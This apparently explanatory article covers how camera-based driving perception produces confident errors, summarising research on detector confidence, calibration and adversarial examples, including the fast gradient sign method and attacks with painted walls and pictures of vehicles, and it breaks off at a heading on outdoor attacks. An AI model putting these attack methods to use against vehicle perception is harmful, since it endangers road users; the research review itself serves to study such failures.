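# How camera-based driving systems misread road scenes with high confidence

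## How a camera system turns images into objects, and what its confidence score means

In March 2025 the YouTube presenter Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer, released a video in which a Tesla Model Y running Autopilot drove into a wall painted to look like the road ahead. *Tesla's Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober* (Rivard, 2025) describes Autopilot as an assistance system that relies on cameras alone. The car hit the wall at 40 mph, according to *Self-Driving Tesla Crashes Into Wall Painted to Look Like a Road* (Robertson, 2025).

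Camera-based driving systems work out from video where a car can safely go. Most published designs depend on a detector, a trained network that marks objects in an image with a box, a class name such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score looks like a probability, and engineers treat it as one when deciding which detections the car should act on. But the same calculation produces both the class name and the score, so an image that causes a wrong name can also cause a wrong score.

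### From pixels to boxes

A camera delivers each frame as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said in his talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that each car has seven or eight cameras, and each camera produces 5-megapixel images at a high frame rate. Each image therefore contains about 15 million numbers.

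The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. In a convolutional network, the usual kind in fast detectors, each layer slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each patch matches them. Early filters respond to edges and changes of colour. Later layers combine those responses into patterns, called features, that tend to go with wheels, legs or windscreens. Training, rather than an engineer, sets the filters, adjusting them over a large set of labelled images until the output agrees with the labels. The resulting features are those that helped to get the training labels right, and they may differ from what a person would look at.

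The network uses the features to compute candidate boxes, far more of them than there are objects. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent member of YOLO, a family of detectors widely used in industry. For an image of 640 by 640 pixels, one of the detector's two output branches produces 8,400 candidates, one for each cell of three grids laid over the image, with 80, 40 and 20 cells on a side. Each candidate has four numbers that define its box and one score for every class. Most of the cells contain road, sky or a fragment of something, and most of the scores are close to zero.

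The system then discards every candidate that scores below a threshold that engineers choose. If the threshold is too high, the detector misses objects that are present. If it is too low, the detector produces false detections, which are reports of objects that are absent or misidentified. *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2023) measured part of this trade-off on an earlier YOLO version, using a standard collection of everyday photographs. Raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.05 lowered average precision, the usual benchmark measure of detector accuracy, from 52.9 to 51.2, because some correct boxes had very low scores. Benchmarks therefore favour a threshold near zero, but a car needs a higher one because its planner would otherwise receive a constant stream of false detections.

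Several of the surviving boxes usually surround the same car. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) describes the standard remedy, non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the rest. Overlap is measured by intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Non-maximum suppression cannot distinguish a duplicate box from one around a close neighbour, so when two people walk shoulder to shoulder, it may keep only one box. YOLO26 can skip this step because its other branch learns to give one box per object and outputs at most 300 detections.

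### From boxes to the brakes

A single frame is too little evidence to brake on, so a tracker links detections over time. It predicts where each known object should appear in the next frame, matches the new boxes to those predictions, and updates its estimate of each object's position and speed. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work recommending that, for video at 30 frames per second, a tracker start following an object after 6 frames of steady detection and drop it after 60 frames without one. At 40 mph, a car covers about 3.6 metres in 6 frames and 36 metres in 60. These settings filter out a false detection that lasts two frames and let the tracker keep following an object that goes undetected for half a second. They do not protect against an error that repeats frame after frame, which a fixed object by the road can cause.

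*ByteTrack* (2021) points out that discarding all low-score boxes does irreversible damage to tracking, because a real object such as a half-hidden pedestrian may score poorly, but that keeping them all lets in more false detections. It matches the high-score boxes first, then checks whether any low-score box fits an object the tracker was already following. This helps with objects that fade from view, but much less with objects that have scored poorly from the start. *ByteTraX* (2026) still lists the loss of correct low-score detections as a bottleneck.

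A box around an object in an image doesn't show how far away the object is. A toy car close to the lens and a real car far away can fill the same pixels, because projection onto a flat sensor discards depth information. Monocular depth estimation, which infers distances from a single image, has to rely on regularities in the training data, such as the usual size of cars and the way lane lines converge. *The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025) traces errors on flat but deceptive surfaces to this reliance on learned expectations. A system can also work out distance from the shift between images taken by two cameras, or between successive frames from a moving one.

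Some systems divide the surroundings into small three-dimensional cells and predict which ones are occupied, either instead of predicting boxes around objects or alongside it. *Scene as Occupancy* (2023) gives the example of a construction vehicle, where a box captures the main body and the cells also capture the crane arm. In principle, cells can also show that an object is there when the system has no class name for it. Tesla's recruitment page, *AI & Robotics*, lists object detection and monocular depth estimation for each camera, as well as networks that merge all the cameras into one view from above.

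Planning software then decides whether to brake. In the simplest version, it divides the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed and brakes if the result is below some limit. For example, an obstacle 30 metres away with a closing speed of 15 metres per second is two seconds away. This kind of planner works from a list of tracked objects that leaves out much of the uncertainty in the original scores. Elluswamy makes a related complaint in the Tesla talk, that the interface between perception and planning loses information and that carrying uncertainty across it is hard.

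Tesla built a single network that takes in video and outputs steering and acceleration, with no explicit step for detecting vehicles or road edges. Engineers can still prompt it for objects or occupied space to help debug it, but Elluswamy calls those outputs auxiliary. In a car built this way, the network still has to do the work of the stages above, though not necessarily as separate steps, and there may be no detection score that controls braking.

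### What the score is and what training rewards

The final layer of a detector yields an unrestricted number for each class, called a logit and written z. A sigmoid function squeezes one logit into the range from 0 to 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2.2 gives 0.90, and a logit of 4.6 gives 0.99. YOLO detectors score each class separately in this way, so the scores for one box need not add up to 1. Other networks use the softmax function, which turns the logits of all K classes into shares of a whole:

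p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose the logits for a box are 5 for car, 3 for truck and 0 for pedestrian. Softmax gives car 0.88, truck 0.12 and pedestrian less than 0.01. Logits of −5, −7 and −10 give the same scores, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A high softmax score therefore means that one class fits better than the others on the list, but the fit may still be poor. If an overturned trailer has no class of its own and the designers haven't added a background class, softmax still divides a total of 1 among the available classes. According to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025), such scores satisfy the basic rules of probability, but this doesn't guarantee that they match how often the network is right.

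Training pushes the system to raise its score on the correct class, even when its answer is already right. The usual penalty for a labelled example, the cross-entropy loss, is −ln(p), where p is the score on the correct class. The loss is 4.6 when p is 0.01, 0.105 when p is 0.9, and 0.010 when p is 0.99. Training therefore penalizes confident errors heavily, but only on images in the training set.

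Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, connect this to overconfidence. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, training keeps raising its scores because that still reduces the loss. In one of their runs, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images rose, so the network was classifying more accurately but its scores were becoming less reliable. With unlimited data, the loss would reach its minimum only at the true probabilities, so the problem comes from training large networks on finite data, not from the formula itself. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of image classifier are both accurate and well calibrated.

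### Calibration and its error measure

Calibration is agreement between scores and accuracy. A detector is perfectly calibrated if, for every score s between 0 and 1,

P(correct | score = s) = s

so that detections scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. For a detector, "correct" needs a definition of its own. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) requires the right class and an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with the real object, and concedes that the cut-off is a matter of choice. A stricter cut-off turns some correct detections into errors and changes the calibration of a detector that has not itself changed.

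No one can check the equation at every possible score, so researchers sort detections into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share that is right. Expected calibration error is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of detections in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b and n is the total. If 80 of 100 detections scored 0.9 are right, and 60 of 100 scored 0.6 are right, the gap is 0.1 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half of the detections, so the error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. Guo and colleagues also use the largest gap, here 0.1, for applications where the worst case matters more than the average.

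A detector with a small calibration error can still make many confident mistakes. Even with perfect calibration, one in ten detections with a score of 0.9 is wrong. A measured calibration error also applies only to the kind of images it was measured on. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in unfamiliar settings, reports that detectors often become overconfident or underconfident in those settings, by amounts that vary with class and object size. The effect also depends on the detector's design. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports calibration errors of no more than 0.03 for YOLO-type detectors in both clear and bad weather, and the largest mismatch between confidence and accuracy for DETR, a transformer-based detector.

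### Wrong name, no report, wrong place

Calibration describes fairly well the kind of failure in which a detector draws a box around a real object but gives it the wrong label with a high score. The detector's output includes the wrong label, so anyone with the correct one can count the error. The effect on driving depends on which objects the detector confuses. The car still brakes for a van labelled as a truck, but it may not brake for a pedestrian labelled as a post if the planner treats posts as stationary.

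When a detector misses an object, it produces no score for it, so there is no low score to serve as a warning. If the detector in the worked example had also overlooked 50 pedestrians, its calibration error would still be 0.05. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) describes this as a serious gap in the safety of automated driving. Training treats everything outside the labelled boxes as background, and the detector gives no probability that an apparently empty stretch of road is really empty. The paper presents a detector that estimates this probability for any region of the image, but it does not claim that the detector finds objects more accurately than the usual designs.

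Detectors miss some objects because of how they were trained. Jocher and colleagues explain that under a common label-assignment scheme, an object smaller than the spacing of the finest grid may match no candidate, so the network learns nothing from it. YOLO26 widens the matching criteria for such objects. Other misses occur when the road scenes differ from the training images. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in which Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one collection of driving images and tested it on another at a fixed threshold. Most of its errors were missed objects. Correcting confidence scores does not recover objects the detector missed. The same review cites work on artificially foggy street scenes, in which correcting the scores improved calibration, but the fog still made the placement of boxes less accurate.

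A system can also respond reasonably to what a surface depicts but misjudge how far away the surface is, as with a nearby wall that carries a picture of a distant road. Wang, He and colleagues (2025) show a related error in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*. They digitally inserted flat pictures of real vehicles, 2 by 4 metres, onto the road surface in recorded driving scenes, and counted any detection with a confidence score above 0.1. Six camera-based detectors that place objects in three dimensions reported a vehicle within 2 metres of the picture in 6% to 45% of trials, compared with about 1.5% or less at the same spots without a picture. The label "vehicle" fits the picture, but there is no vehicle at that spot. Many depth networks also output a distance for each pixel without a confidence score, so there is no calibration to check.

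### What cameras, radar and lidar measure

A camera measures the brightness and colour of light arriving from each direction. This information makes signs, lane markings and traffic lights legible, but it doesn't include a direct measurement of distance. Radar measures distance by sending out radio waves and timing the echo, and it measures closing speed from the shift in the echo's frequency. It works in darkness and copes well with fog, but it captures shapes coarsely and cannot read signs. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and it combines many thousands of them into a detailed three-dimensional outline. An opaque wall reflects the pulse from its actual position, whatever is painted on it. Lidar has more trouble with glass, mirrors and heavy fog.

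Researchers who study depth errors use lidar as the reference for this reason. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a stereo camera to photograph 72 real scenes containing pictures, screens, mirrors and other objects that can cause depth errors. They measured the true distances with a lidar-based depth camera fixed beside it, but still had to exclude some readings as unreliable.

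### Driver assistance, and confidence that outsiders cannot read

Driver assistance systems steer and brake while a human driver must supervise. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, follows a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 2 systems control both speed and steering under a driver's supervision. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which aim to do the whole task, within stated conditions, with no driver involved. NHTSA warns car buyers that even the highest level on sale demands their undivided attention. With driver assistance, the human is the backup for every failure described above and has to notice it unaided if the system gives no warning, while a driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to notice it.

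Researchers who run a detector themselves can read its confidence score from the output, but they can't do this with a car on sale. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They could not inspect the software, because manufacturers keep it secret and no general method exists for reconstructing it, so they judged success by whether the car displayed the sign. The display was an indirect measure of detection, because the cars commonly stored a sign once they had detected it and kept it until they had driven past.

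Crashes are even harder to interpret, because a car can fail to brake for an obstacle for several reasons. The system may have produced no candidate box, or a box that scored just under the threshold. It may have detected the obstacle but placed it too far away, or tracked it correctly and then planned badly. Only some of these failures involve a high score for a wrong answer, and they look the same from outside the car. Even access to the software may not be enough to identify the cause. Motional, a company that develops driverless cars, describes its own kind of neural network as a black box that engineers cannot readily inspect. *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a page from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, calls for requirements on what such vehicles must record. Without a record of the system's internal outputs, the claim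 that a car was confident rests on the fact that it neither braked nor gave a warning.

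## 2013 to 2019: laboratory evidence that image networks can be certain and wrong

Most of the early evidence about misplaced confidence comes from image classifiers, networks that give a whole image one label and a score. They use the same kinds of layers as detectors and end in the same softmax or sigmoid, but they don't draw boxes around objects. Researchers tested them on a few standard image collections: MNIST (small greyscale handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes).

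Guo and colleagues recall that in 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found neural networks typically well calibrated on two-class problems, which gave some reason to trust the networks' confidence scores. Later experiments undermined that trust. Adversarial patterns still lack an accepted explanation, and temperature scaling is still widely used, but some newer families of classifier no longer show the overconfidence on ordinary images that Guo and colleagues measured.

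### Small changes that cause confident errors

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label. For an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they wanted the change r that solves

minimize ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

where ‖r‖ is the overall size of the change. Solving this exactly is too hard for a deep network, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for label l. On AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier, this turned randomly chosen photographs into images that looked the same to a person but that the network labelled "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065. They also altered photographs of cars so that a car classifier built on another network no longer recognized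 them.

Researchers call such an altered image an adversarial example and the computed change an adversarial pattern. On MNIST, adversarial patterns with an average size of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Much larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

The patterns also transferred, meaning that a pattern computed on one network caused errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST's 60,000 training images in half and trained a network on each half. Patterns computed on the first network caused errors in the second on 5.9% of images, and on 43% after the researchers enlarged the patterns to an average size of 0.1. Random noise of that size caused errors on less than 3%. An attacker might therefore succeed without access to the target network, though less often.

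Szegedy and colleagues reported error rates and not confidence scores. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reported both, and they replaced the slow search with a single step called the fast gradient sign method:

change = e × sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the training loss, and its gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the loss. The method moves every pixel by the same small amount e in the direction that increases the loss. In the paper's best-known example, GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with a score of 57.7%. After a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, the network labelled it "gibbon" with a score of 99.3%.

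The same happened across whole test sets. On MNIST, with a much larger e of 0.25 that still left the digits legible, a maxout network (a design whose units output the largest of several weighted sums) misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. On CIFAR-10, with e at 0.1, a similar network misclassified 87.15% of the images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels. A system that accepted every label with confidence above 90% would have accepted many of these errors. However, the researchers altered digital image files, which an attacker beside a road cannot reach. Outdoor attacks with printed patterns came later.

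### The linear argument

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a short calculation. Suppose a classifier computes its logit as a weighted sum of n inputs:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker may change each input by at most e. The most damaging choice is to add e wherever the weight is positive and subtract e wherever it is negative, so that every change pushes z upwards. Input i then contributes e × |wᵢ|, and the total shift is

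e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = e·m·n

where m is the mean absolute weight. Take an image with n = 10,000 inputs, m = 0.05 and e = 0.01. Each input changes by one hundredth of its range, but the logit shifts by 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5. If the logit was −2, the sigmoid output was 12%. It is now 3, and the output is 95%.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight had an absolute value of 0.05, changes with random signs would typically shift the logit by e·m·√n, or 0.05, and move the output by about half a percentage point. This is why a network can work well despite camera noise and still fail on a computed pattern no stronger than the noise. The shift from a computed pattern need not grow in proportion to the number of pixels, because networks with more inputs usually have smaller weights.

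Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common deep networks behave almost linearly because designers choose functions that make training easy. For comparison, they tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives a high score only to inputs close to stored reference points. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered MNIST images, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. However, its confidence on clean images was only 60.6%, and RBF networks generalize poorly, so the design was not a practical replacement.

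Adding altered images to the training set, a method called adversarial training, cut the maxout network's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%, so its confidence score was not a reliable warning of errors.

### Competing explanations

Several observations support the linear account. When Goodfellow and colleagues gradually increased the size of the change to a test image, the logits changed along nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over wide ranges. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples might sit in tiny scattered pockets. Broad regions make it easier to explain why the same altered image can fool different models, because the added pattern only has to point in roughly the right direction. When a maxout network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an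 altered image, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

There is also direct evidence against the linear explanation. A piecewise linear network divides the space of possible images into regions and behaves linearly inside each one. If linearity were the full explanation, an image and its altered copy should tend to lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lay in different regions, and that the network was significantly less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The linear calculation still shows how small changes can add up, but it does not explain why trained networks are so sensitive in these directions.

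Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed adversarial examples to patterns in the training images. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning it helps predict the label. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. Some features are useful but not robust. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so the network learns these features too, and an attacker can then make them indicate the wrong label with changes too small for a person to notice.

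To test this, the researchers altered a training image, such as a dog, slightly until a standard network labelled it "cat", then stored it as a cat in a new training set. To a person, the new set looked mislabelled throughout. They trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs with correct labels. Guessing would give 10% accuracy, and normal training gave 95.3%. The network trained on the altered set reached 63.3% when the wrong labels were chosen at random, and 43.7% when they followed a fixed rule, such as every dog becoming a cat. In the fixed-rule version, the visible content of each image pointed to the wrong answer, so the network must have learned something useful from the nearly invisible changes.

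They also did the reverse, building a training set that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a network that was accurate on both normal and attacked images. The theory also explains why patterns made to fool one network can fool another, since separate networks trained on similar photographs should pick up similar fragile features. Among five network designs, those that learned more from the mislabelled set were also fooled more often by patterns made for the original network.

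There is strong evidence that fragile, predictive features exist, but weaker evidence that they explain all adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that carry no useful features and do not transfer to other networks. According to *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), these features worked in ordinary supervised training in later experiments, but performed poorly in self-supervised learning, where a network trains without labels, and when reused for other tasks. They therefore look more like by-products of one way of training than general properties of objects. Human vision also differs less sharply from machine vision than the theory suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, which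 labels computers would give to most of the adversarial images they saw.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that no explanation of adversarial examples has won wide acceptance, and they propose superposition as one. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by having features share units. Slightly activating many overlapping features can then add up to a strong false activation of another. In small artificial networks that packed up to 100 features into 20 units, more overlap made the network more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced the overlap, and only with an indirect measure.

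These accounts are partly compatible. Each describes a change that raises the same internal sums a real object would, so the wrong label gets a higher score.

### Near-certain labels for meaningless images

Adversarial examples start from a real photograph, but Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from unrecognizable images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. Their evolutionary algorithm kept a population of images, changed them at random, and retained the image that scored highest for each class. One version changed pixels independently and produced images resembling television static. The other changed a small formula that computed the whole image, which favoured symmetry and repeated shapes.

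On MNIST, both versions of the algorithm soon produced unrecognizable images that a network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. ImageNet was harder. After 20,000 rounds, the static images had a median confidence of only 21.59%, although for 45 classes the algorithm found images that scored at least 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, similar to the scores of natural photographs.

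Many patterned images contained a feature typical of the class the network assigned them. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. When the researchers removed some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it, even where no real object has so many. Nguyen and colleagues inferred that networks rely on small and medium-sized details more than on an object's overall structure.

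One explanation for high scores on images unlike the training photographs is the way a classifier divides up the space of possible images. It learns boundaries between classes, and the region it assigns to a class can be much larger than the part that training photographs occupy. An image deep inside that region can score highly without resembling any of those photographs.

The researchers added the meaningless images to the training set as a new class, retrained the network, and evolved fresh images against it. On MNIST, 15 rounds made no difference. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence score from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures made with the same kind of formula into the new class. It had learned the general look of formula-made images, which wouldn't necessarily help with other kinds of meaningless input.

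Random noise can cause an image network to make confident errors. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 noise images to a maxout network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. In 98.35% of cases, the network gave some digit a score above 0.5, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those errors. Replacing the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, as YOLO detectors do, allows a network to reject every class. This change reduced the error rate to 68%, with an average confidence of 87.9%.

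### Overconfidence on ordinary images, and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on unaltered photographs from CIFAR-100. They used reliability diagrams, which group predictions by confidence score and plot each group's accuracy against its score. Bars follow the diagonal when a network is well calibrated and fall below it when the network is overconfident. LeNet's bars stayed close to the diagonal. The ResNet was more accurate, but its bars fell well below the diagonal because its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

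The expected calibration error, computed with 15 bins, was 4.85% for LeNet and 16.53% for the ResNet. Across the image and text datasets, most networks had an error between 4% and 10%.

They varied the design and training of the networks to look for causes:

- Making a ResNet deeper or wider reduced its classification errors but increased its calibration error.
- Batch normalization, which rescales the values passing between layers and makes deep networks easier to train, slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network and made its calibration worse.
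- Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had gone out of fashion. Using more of it kept improving calibration well beyond the level that gave the best accuracy.

Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim that any of these causes the miscalibration, but the pattern fits their account of how large networks become overconfident during training. Engineers chose designs for their accuracy, and measuring accuracy would not have shown that calibration was getting worse.

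Temperature scaling, the remedy that worked best on images, adds a single number T to a network that has already been trained. It divides every logit by T before the softmax:

q_k = e^(z_k/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + e^(z_2/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

A T of 1 leaves the scores unchanged, and a higher T makes them more even. In the earlier example, a box had logits of 5 for car, 3 for truck and 0 for pedestrian, and softmax gave car 0.88. With T = 2, the logits become 2.5, 1.5 and 0, and the scores become 0.69 for car, 0.25 for truck and 0.06 for pedestrian. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network gives the same label and its accuracy does not change. Engineers find T by minimizing the cross-entropy loss on a set of labelled images kept out of training, which takes a fraction of a second.

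Temperature scaling reduced a ResNet's calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100, and a 152-layer ResNet's from 5.48% to 1.86% on ImageNet. A more flexible method, which multiplies the logits by a learned matrix, increased the CIFAR-100 error to 25.49% because it overfitted the small set of held-out images. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes temperature scaling as widely adopted, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) studies its mathematical properties.

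Temperature scaling corrects a network's confidence only on average across many images. It assumes that the images the network processes in use come from the same source as those used to choose T, and an adversarial example or a strange road scene breaks that assumption. It also barely affects extreme scores. With two classes, T = 2 reduces a lead of 20 logits to 10, and the score is still above 0.9999. Later work on calibrating object detectors also had to account for the position of the bounding box.

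### Using the score to flag errors

A badly calibrated score can still be useful if it is usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this by checking how well each image's highest softmax score separated errors from correct answers. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen error. It is 50% for a useless score and 100% for a perfect one.

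| Collection | Share of images misclassified | AUROC | Average score on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |

Confidence scores were usually higher for correct answers than for errors, but the numbers could mislead when read alone. Errors on CIFAR-10 had an average score of 80%, which looks safe without that comparison. An engineer could use such data to set an alarm threshold, but because errors are rare, the alarm would also flag many correct answers. On CIFAR-10, averaged over the range from catching few errors to catching all of them, only about 43% of the flagged images were real errors. In a car, each false alarm might cause needless braking or driver warnings.

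Hendrycks and Gimpel ran the same test on images from outside the training collection. When they gave a CIFAR-10 network photographs of general scenes, the AUROC was 95% and the average score was 72%. An MNIST network assigned average scores of 91% to random noise and 92% to images of printed letters, although none of these images contained a handwritten digit.

Other researchers soon improved on this. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) widened the gap in scores between familiar and unfamiliar images by combining temperature scaling with a small computed change to each input. In one comparison, this cut the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the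 plain highest score as a baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass".

### What happens far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that one common type of network must become overconfident on some inputs. A ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums is piecewise linear, which means it divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

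The proof follows a ray. Take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. The ray can cross only finitely many regions, and because each region is convex, the ray cannot leave one and come back. Beyond some value of α it therefore stays in a single region for good. There, the logit for class k is

z_k(αx) = α·s_k + a_k

where s_k and a_k are fixed numbers. The gap between classes k and j is α(s_k − s_j) + (a_k − a_j). If class k has the largest slope, its lead over every other class grows without limit, and its softmax score tends to 1. Suppose two classes have logits of 2α + 1 and α + 3. The gap is α − 2, so the first class scores 0.27 at α = 1, 0.95 at α = 5 and 0.9997 at α = 10. Nothing in the input has changed except its scale.

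The theorem requires that no two classes have identical linear parts in any region. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would almost always meet this condition. The result then holds for almost every starting input x, and it covers convolutional and residual networks, leaky ReLUs, and average or maximum pooling. Temperature scaling cannot prevent this overconfidence, because the gap still grows without limit when divided by a fixed T.

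The theorem does not directly apply to images, since pixel values have a maximum and a camera can't produce an input arbitrarily far away. It doesn't specify which class wins or how far along the ray the score becomes high. It doesn't cover networks that are not piecewise linear, such as transformers with standard attention layers. It also doesn't cover detectors with a separate sigmoid for each class, because all their logits could fall along the ray and every score could tend to 0.

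Hein and colleagues therefore tested images with valid pixel values. They scaled up random noise until a network classified it with 99.9% confidence, then clipped the pixels to the valid range. Depending on the dataset, networks still classified between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images with more than 95% confidence. A network trained on CIFAR-10 also averaged 80% confidence on photographs of house numbers, compared with 95% on its own test images.

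They then trained networks to give low scores to noise, including noise computed to raise the score. This cut the CIFAR-10 network's average score on noise from 0.83 to 0.10, and on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26, without harming its accuracy. But on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10 but show other classes, the average score stayed at 0.76. That result matters most for driving, because a scene on the road that is unlike those in the training data usually still looks like a road scene.

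### Familiar vehicles in unfamiliar poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) came closer to driving in *Strike (with) a Pose* by showing networks known objects from unusual angles. They bought detailed 3D computer models of 20 vehicles and 10 other objects found on streets, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. To check that the renderings were realistic enough, they first tested Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, on common views of the objects. It labelled 83% of these images correctly, compared with 77% of real ImageNet photographs.

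They then rotated each object at random and moved it around the camera's view, under three lighting levels and against a plain background. For the median object, Inception-v3 labelled only 3.09% of the images correctly. A tilt of about 8 degrees from a correctly labelled pose could change the label. Lighting made little difference.

The 3% figure does not estimate how often failures happen on the road, because random rotation gives an upside-down bus the same weight as an upright one, and many of the objects were far from the camera. Most of the errors also had low scores. The median score was 0.41 for correct answers and 0.21 for wrong ones, so an alarm of the kind Hendrycks and Gimpel studied could have caught many of the errors. The confident errors were still numerous and varied. The 30 objects received 797 different wrong labels with scores of at least 0.7, with a median of 240 per object.

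Alcorn and colleagues took poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a score of at least 0.9 and tested other networks on them. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 99.4%. YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different collection of photographs, misclassified 75.5% of those showing the 13 objects it had classes for. The researchers had not computed a pattern for any of these networks or altered the objects' shape or surface. They suggest that people tend to photograph objects from a few usual angles, so training images contain few others, and that networks may also fail when a pose differs slightly from those they were trained on.

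Adding images of the 30 objects in difficult poses to AlexNet's training set cut its error rate on random poses of those objects from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven objects not in the training set, the error rate was still 89.2%, and AlexNet gave a third of all the images a wrong label with a score above 0.7.

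## 2017 to 2021: stickers, lane marks and projected images that fool detectors outdoors

When an attacker prints or projects an image beside a road, the network receives it through a camera whose distance and angle to the image change with every frame. In 2016 Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered photographs, photographed the prints with a phone, and found that many still fooled a classifier. However, they held the phone close to the page and roughly parallel to it. In 2017 two research groups tested altered stop signs from moving cars and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

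### Why a detector and a classifier gave different answers

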